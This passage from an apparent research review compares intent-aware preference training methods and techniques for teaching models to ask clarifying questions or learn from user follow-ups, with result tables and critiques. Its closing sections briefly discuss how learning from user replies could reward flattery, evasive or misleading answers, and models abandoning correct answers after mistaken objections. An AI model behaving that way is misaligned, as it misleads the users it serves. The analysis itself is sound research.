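| Real-pref, win rate | 43.3 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Real-pref, intent match | 57.2 | 67.2 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Attack-pref, win rate | 31.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| Attack-pref, intent match | 28.8 | 39.5 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Attack-pref, defence rate | 17.8 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, win rate | 41.3 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
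| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, intent match | 50.8 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 77.8 |

| Pythia-2.8B | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-pref, win rate | 29.7 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Real-pref, intent match | 7.6 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 37.2 | 53.2 |
| Attack-pref, win rate | 20.7 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| Attack-pref, intent match | 17.5 | 26.6 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
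| Attack-pref, defence rate | 19.4 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 60.3 | 71.6 |
| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, win rate | 25.4 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 47.4 |
| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, intent match | 12.1 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 37.9 |

A-IPO comes first in every row except one, where DPO leads by 0.1 points. It also comes first in how similar its answers are to the benchmark's preferred answers and in how often the predicted intent matches the label. It's unclear what the second measure means for DPO, which has no intent classifier.

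The paper's abstract describes the gains as improvements over "existing baselines", but all five headline figures are gains over the untrained models. The gains over DPO and GDPO are much smaller:

| Headline measure | Gain over untrained model | Gain over DPO | Gain over GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-pref, win rate (GPT-2 Large) | 24.8 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Real-pref, intent match (Pythia) | 45.6 | 21.7 | 16.0 |
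| Attack-pref, answer similarity (GPT-2 Large) | 38.6 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Attack-pref, defence rate (Pythia) | 52.2 | 30.5 | 11.3 |
| GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, predicted intent (Pythia) | 54.6 | 16.9 | 17.6 |

The test sets have between 496 and 731 prompts, so a difference in win rate between two models has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points. Only two of A-IPO's six win-rate leads over GDPO are clearly larger than chance would produce, those with GPT-2 Large on Real-pref and Pythia on Attack-pref. But five of its six leads in intent match exceed the margin of error. These estimates don't account for variation between training runs.

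Some of the absolute scores are hard to believe. GPT-4 judged that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with no training in following instructions, gave a better answer than GPT-4's own preferred answer on 43.3% of Real-pref prompts. GPT-2 Large also expressed the right opinion on 50.8% of the survey questions, while the larger Pythia model did so on 12.1%. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large three examples and a survey question, only 16% of its answers expressed the opinion it had just stated, and one sample was close to gibberish. The two groups used different prompts and measures, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4 was a lenient or unreliable judge in the newer tests. The comparisons between trained models could still be useful if GPT-4 was equally lenient towards all of them.

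### Which part of A-IPO helps?

Wang and colleagues tested A-IPO without each of its main parts. They first removed the similarity bonus, then restored it and gave every prompt the same average intent, so the policy learned nothing about the particular request. Both changes lowered every score, and fixing the intent always lowered it more than removing the bonus.

| Measure | A-IPO | No similarity bonus | Fixed intent | GDPO | DPO |
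|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-pref, win rate (GPT-2 Large) | 68.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 58.6 |
| Real-pref, win rate (Pythia) | 41.6 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 31.9 |
| Attack-pref, defence rate (GPT-2 Large) | 73.5 | 69.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Attack-pref, defence rate (Pythia) | 71.6 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 41.1 |

The best evidence for A-IPO is its comparison with a variant that uses a fixed intent. This is a fairer test than the comparison with DPO because both versions use the same loss. On Real-pref with GPT-2 Large, the fixed-intent variant does about as well as DPO, and predicting an intent for each prompt raises the win rate by 9.7 points.

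The benefit of the similarity bonus is harder to explain. On GPT-2 Large, the bonus accounts for 6.0 of the 6.3 points by which A-IPO beats GDPO on Real-pref. Yet the published loss gives the policy no direct gradient from the bonus, and the version in the theorems weakens the push towards the chosen answer. The bonus may have helped by changing the classifier's predictions, or the code may differ from the equations. Publishing the similarity scores and gradients from a training run would help show which explanation is right.

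Wang and colleagues attribute the strong defence rates mainly to the intent variable. On Pythia, however, the variant with a fixed intent scores 23.1 points above DPO, so most of A-IPO's 30.5-point lead over DPO doesn't come from predicting intent. DPO lowered the defence rate from 58.8% after SFT to 41.1%, which suggests that the DPO training went badly.

### What the baselines had to work with

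A-IPO used information that some of its rivals lacked. Its classifier was trained on intent labels and also took the fact-checked text from Wikipedia as input. DPO apparently had neither, since the paper describes it as training only on prompts and pairs of answers. Adding the predicted intent to DPO's prompts as plain text would show whether A-IPO's special loss is necessary. Pitis and colleagues had already found that a sentence of context greatly improves a reward model's accuracy.

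All the methods used the same $\beta$ and learning rate, but Wang and colleagues also tried six combinations of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for A-IPO and chose the best on validation data. DPO's results can depend heavily on its settings, so the shared values may not have suited it, particularly on Pythia.

GDPO's scores suggest that it was also at a disadvantage. It is designed to represent many opinions, but on GlobalOpinionQA-Ext only the most popular one counts as correct. GDPO's lead over DPO in intent match there was only 0.6 and 1.7 points. Its lead was larger in Yao and colleagues' own tests on American survey data, which measured how often an answer expressed the opinion that the model had first chosen. GDPO raised this from DPO's 44.1% to 62.7% on GPT-2 Large, and from 46.9% to 58.2% on Pythia. The measures differ, though, because Wang and colleagues compared answers with the labelled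 opinion instead of the model's chosen one.

A-IPO's need for intent labels also limits where developers can use it, since ordinary preference data don't include them. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trains a model to write down the user's likely intent before answering, but bases the reward only on the answer, so it doesn't need intent labels. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grades how well the answer covers a list of things that this user needed, and the reward also includes a penalty for length. Developers still need such a list for each question. Since nothing grades the stated intent, the model can guess it wrongly and still receive a high reward if the answer covers the list.

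## Learning intent from clarifying questions and follow-up messages (2024–2026)

A-IPO predicts intent from the prompt alone, so it can't help when the prompt contains no clue to that intent. A model can find out more by asking the user before it answers, and developers can learn more from what users write afterwards. Ordinary preference data suit neither purpose well, because each label covers a single reply.

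### Why labels on single replies reward guessing

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it should bring to the final outcome:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's reply and $U(y)$ is the value of outcome $y$ to the user. Suppose again that 60% of users want a short answer and 40% a detailed one, and that the right kind is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0. The best guess, a short answer, is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 1, so the question has a value of 0.4. If 95% wanted a short answer, the value would be only 0.05, which may not justify the interruption.

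An annotator who compares single replies never sees this gain. The 60% who read the prompt as a request for a short answer find that answer complete and see a clarifying question as a delay, so the majority label goes to the guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this is why chatbots so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024).

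In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found questions in 13.8% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. GPT-4 made those preference judgements, so the bias against questions isn't limited to human annotators. They also had models write the supporter's next message in emotional support conversations between people. A Mistral 7B model's agreement with the human supporters about when to ask a clarifying question fell as DPO training on UltraFeedback continued (a correlation of −0.78 between agreement and the number of training steps).

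The evidence that DPO made questions rarer is weaker. Follow-up questions appeared in 20.0% of the Mistral model's messages after SFT and 16.0% after DPO, a drop within the margin of error. Clarifying questions appeared in fewer than 1% at both stages. Human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of messages and clarifying questions in 3.1%. Shaikh and colleagues found that, in Llama 7B models trained with human preferences, DPO reduced questions and acknowledgements by an average of 12.1%, and PPO by 7.0%.

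When told to ask more follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 asked them in 42.3% of messages, up from 10.8%, but its agreement with people about when to ask remained poor.

### Double-turn preferences

Zhang and colleagues label a question by the answers it leads to. They call these double-turn preferences, because the label depends on the model's second reply as well as its first. They worked with short factual questions from Google searches, for which several annotators had recorded the answers they considered correct. Each distinct answer stands for a simulated user who meant the question in a particular way. The procedure has five steps:

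1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions.
2. For each candidate, a second model replies as each simulated user would, given the answer that user expects.
3. A third model reads the reply and answers the original question.
4. The candidate's score is the share of users who receive the answer they expected.
5. Pairs of candidates with different scores become preference pairs for DPO.

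To teach a model when to ask, they add a direct answer to the candidates and score it in the same way. Suppose a user's question about football has one answer for soccer and another for American football. A direct answer can match only one, so it scores at most 0.5, while a clarifying question that leads to both answers scores 1 and becomes the chosen reply. Ties go to the direct answer. This is equivalent to subtracting a tiny penalty for asking, since any improvement in the score is enough to justify a clarifying question.

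The score weights each reading equally, however rare. If 95% of people mean soccer, the question still gains 0.5 in the example, although it would help only one user in twenty. Weighting each intent by how often users have it, as in Pitis and colleagues' formalism, would avoid this.

The table shows results on 1,960 test questions. F1 is scored out of 100 and is highest when a model gives all the expected answers and no others. The reward model in the fourth row was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

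| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Chooses, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Always asks, DPO with a reward model's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, DPO with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

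Double-turn labels beat the reward model's labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions and used the same loss, so this is good evidence that the labels helped.

Some of the benefit of asking clarifying questions may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. On questions with only one accepted answer, asking raised Llama 3's F1 from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help a model recall facts even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user knows the answer, unlike most people who ask a factual question. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

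The models were less good at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked on 56% of questions and scored 8.5 points lower than the version that always asked. Its choice to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice that asked equally often and 59.0% for a separate classifier. On a second measure, where a direct answer counts only if the question was unambiguous and the answer correct, the model scored 61.9%, above both random choice (55.4%) and the classifier (57.7%). These results fit the training labels, which reward asking when it leads to a correct answer, whether or not people would find the question ambiguous.

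### STaR-GATE and ACT

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to everyday requests, such as asking for a book recommendation. One model plays a user with an invented personality, and GPT-4, which is given the personality, writes an ideal answer. The model being trained holds ten conversations with each user about each task, asking up to three questions in each. The best conversation is the one that makes GPT-4's answer most probable under the original model.

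STaR-GATE then runs SFT on the best of the ten conversations and discards the other nine. It does not penalise the model for asking questions. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained Mistral 7B model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. The win rate fell to 65% when a different model played the users, and to 62% with a third model in that role.

The gain came partly from better questions, but much of it came from learning to use the replies. When the original model wrote the final answers in both cases, the trained model's questions won only 57% of comparisons. Training on the questions alone was even worse, because the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking.

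Zhang and colleagues tested a similar probability score as a way to label questions for DPO. It did worse than checking whether the final answer was correct, by 5.6 points on Llama 2, 0.6 on Llama 3 and 2.4 on Gemma.

Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) more directly teaches a model when to ask a clarifying question and when to answer. The method, introduced in *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), starts from conversations in which the correct action is already known. The recorded reply is the chosen one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that takes the opposite action. Training uses the DPO loss and samples new replies from the policy. A sampled reply that takes the wrong action replaces the rejected reply. If the sampled reply takes the right action, a simulated user answers any questions until the policy gives a final answer. The whole exchange then becomes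 the new chosen example if the outcome is good, or the new rejected example if it is bad.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 50 conversations from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The first column below measures how well a model chooses between asking and answering, giving both actions equal weight. The second measures the quality of answers after a clarifying question.

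| Training | Choice of action, F1 | Answers after a question, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on pairs from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT without fresh samples | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Fresh samples improved both measures, while simulated conversations mostly improved how well the model used the user's reply. ACT's advantage over SFT shrank with more data. At 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 for its choice of action and SFT scored 86.9.

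ACT did not always learn when to ask. In a reading-comprehension test where few questions needed clarification, its F1 for the choice of action was 53.3 after 250 conversations, while a model that never asked would have scored about 47. ACT also has no penalty for asking a question. It copies the labels for when to ask, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be subjective.

### Disagreement and missing details as rewards

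The two methods from 2026 have moved from DPO to reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, look for ambiguity without any human labels. Five different language models answer each request, and software groups the answers by meaning. If a fraction $p_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$, the disagreement is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when all five answers match and 0.50 when one differs. CLAIM takes an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarification, so one differing answer is enough. It then generates three questions, simulates a reply to each, has the five models answer again, and chooses the question that reduces the entropy most.

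However, models can disagree because some lack the knowledge to answer, and they can agree because they all make the same assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and a second judge decides when that judgement conflicts with the signal from the models' agreement or disagreement. The two signals conflicted on 52% of the training requests, so the final labels depend heavily on the second judge.

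An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from about 10,000 of these examples, first through SFT and then through GRPO, with a reward for matching the generated labels. There was no separate cost for asking. The table compares its accuracy at deciding whether to ask with that of ClariLM, an earlier method that used 120,000 examples, including preference data:

| Test | Requests that need a question | ClariLM | CLAIM |
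|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | 61.9% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the data. But a model that always asked a question would score 88.0% on IN3, slightly more than CLAIM. The 65.2% result is also modest, since guessing scores 50% on that test. CLAIM handles only a single question, not a longer exchange.

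Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask several questions in a row. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own version. If $k$ details are missing, the reward is the share that the assistant recovers:

$$u_{\mathrm{rec}}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

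where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if a judge finds detail $i$ in the final description and 0 otherwise. The update is a version of GRPO, with 32 conversations about each request. A question has no price. Instead, the assistant gets exactly $k$ questions in training, or fewer when a simulated user loses patience.

With simulated users who answered every question, Qwen3-8B recovered 78.2% of details after training, up from 27.7%, using the same number of questions. When neither version could ask questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the original (13.6% against 14.8%), so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When the trained model had to decide for itself when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details. This is unsurprising, because it never made that decision in training.

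This study also has the best evidence on whether skills learned from simulated users carry over to people. In it, 76 participants described an image they could see, then answered as many questions as they liked. The trained assistant's questions raised the description's similarity to the reference by 0.035, compared with 0.018 for the original model's. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the original, and finished each round about a minute and a half sooner with the trained one. However, they had to read longer questions and write longer answers.

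The participants still behaved differently from the simulated users, who lost patience at random, however useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped when they felt they had said enough. Training with impatient simulated users brought no benefit even when the test users were impatient in the same way. The participants also had a fixed target in front of them. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that in other tasks people may discover or change what they want during the conversation.

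The methods differ mainly in how they judge a question:

| Method | What makes a question good | Training | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-turn preferences (2024) | More simulated users get the answer they expect | SFT, DPO | Ties go to the direct answer |
| STaR-GATE (2024) | It makes an ideal answer more probable | SFT | None |
| ACT (2024) | It matches the labelled action and leads to a good answer | DPO with fresh samples | None |
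| CLAIM (August 2026) | It reduces disagreement among five models | SFT, GRPO | None |
| Pranav M R and colleagues (October 2026) | It recovers missing details | GRPO without SFT | None, but a limited number of questions |

None of them sets an explicit price that a developer could raise or lower to suit how much users dislike being asked.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Users also reveal their intent without being asked, by complaining about an answer or requesting a change. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find such messages in 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. The answer that prompted a complaint became the rejected answer in a preference pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and used that summary to write the chosen answer. This produced 20,281 pairs.

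When GPT-4 compared the two answers using the summary, it chose its own rewritten answers more than 70% of the time, but without the summary it didn't reliably choose the answer written to suit the user. However, the chosen answers come from a different model than many of the rejected ones, so training on these pairs can teach GPT-4's general habits as well as the users' preferences, just as delta learning passed on unintended behaviour.

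### Learning from token probabilities in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need no rewritten answer. They rely on a model's ability to improve its reply once it has seen the user's reaction. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's next message. The model calculates the probability of each token in its answer twice, with and without the next message in the prompt:

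$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training makes a token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_t$. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only yes or no, receives a full sentence and complains. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% without seeing the complaint and 95% after seeing it, while the probability of the explanation's first word drops from 60% to 5%. Then $A_t$ is +0.31 for "yes" and −2.48 for the first word of the explanation, so training mainly discourages the explanation. If the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are usually similar, so training has little effect.

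SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning, not a variant of DPO, and uses no preference pairs or reward model. On the model's own answers, its average update is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the model without the message to a fixed copy given the message.

The main experiments used about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain around 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those answers, so this was offline training and the update is only an approximation. Scores before and after training were:

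| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

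Most of the gains are small. On AlpacaEval 2, only Qwen3 4B's gain of 8.2 points is clearly larger than the margin of error. SFT on the recorded answers cut the same model's score to 18.9%, so the gain didn't come from copying them. Qwen3 8B reached 50.7% when trained on randomly chosen conversations instead of WildFeedback's selection. The main experiments don't include DPO on WildFeedback's pairs, so they don't show whether the new update uses the messages better than DPO does.

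Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted a model to one user at a time. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, its win rate over the original model passed 85% after 50 exchanges. The model also adapted when the user's preferences were reversed. But one language model both simulated the user and judged the results, and nobody has repeated the test with people.

This approach is better suited to learning lasting preferences than the intent behind a single request, because training changes how the model responds to the original prompt, before any follow-up exists. If two people send the same prompt and later reveal opposite wishes, training on their follow-ups pushes the same response probabilities in opposite directions.

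### Who replies, and what their replies reward

Which preference the model learns then depends on which users reply. Suppose a model gives 100 people a short answer, which suits 60 of them. If a tenth of the satisfied users reply and half of the dissatisfied ones do, 20 of the 26 replies will ask for more detail, although most users were satisfied. Real conversations show a similar imbalance. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 12.8% of conversations, with dissatisfaction 2.5 times as common. Kleine Buening and colleagues drop any exchange without a follow-up, so their method can't learn from users who left without replying, whether they got what they wanted or gave up.

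User satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of quality. Shi and colleagues count thanks and praise as signs of a good answer, but people may thank a model for flattering them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning from follow-up messages could reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their update can't separate honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, to guide how the model interprets it.

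Mistaken objections are a particular risk. If a user rejects a correct answer and the model tends to give in, the correct answer becomes less probable once the objection is in the context. A fall from 90% to 30% gives an $A_t$ of −1.10, and training then makes the model less likely to give the correct answer initially. The benchmarks in the table wouldn't detect this, because they don't test how a model responds to a mistaken objection. Olmo 3 7B would be a good model to check, since Blank and colleagues found that it abandoned correct answers more often after DPO.
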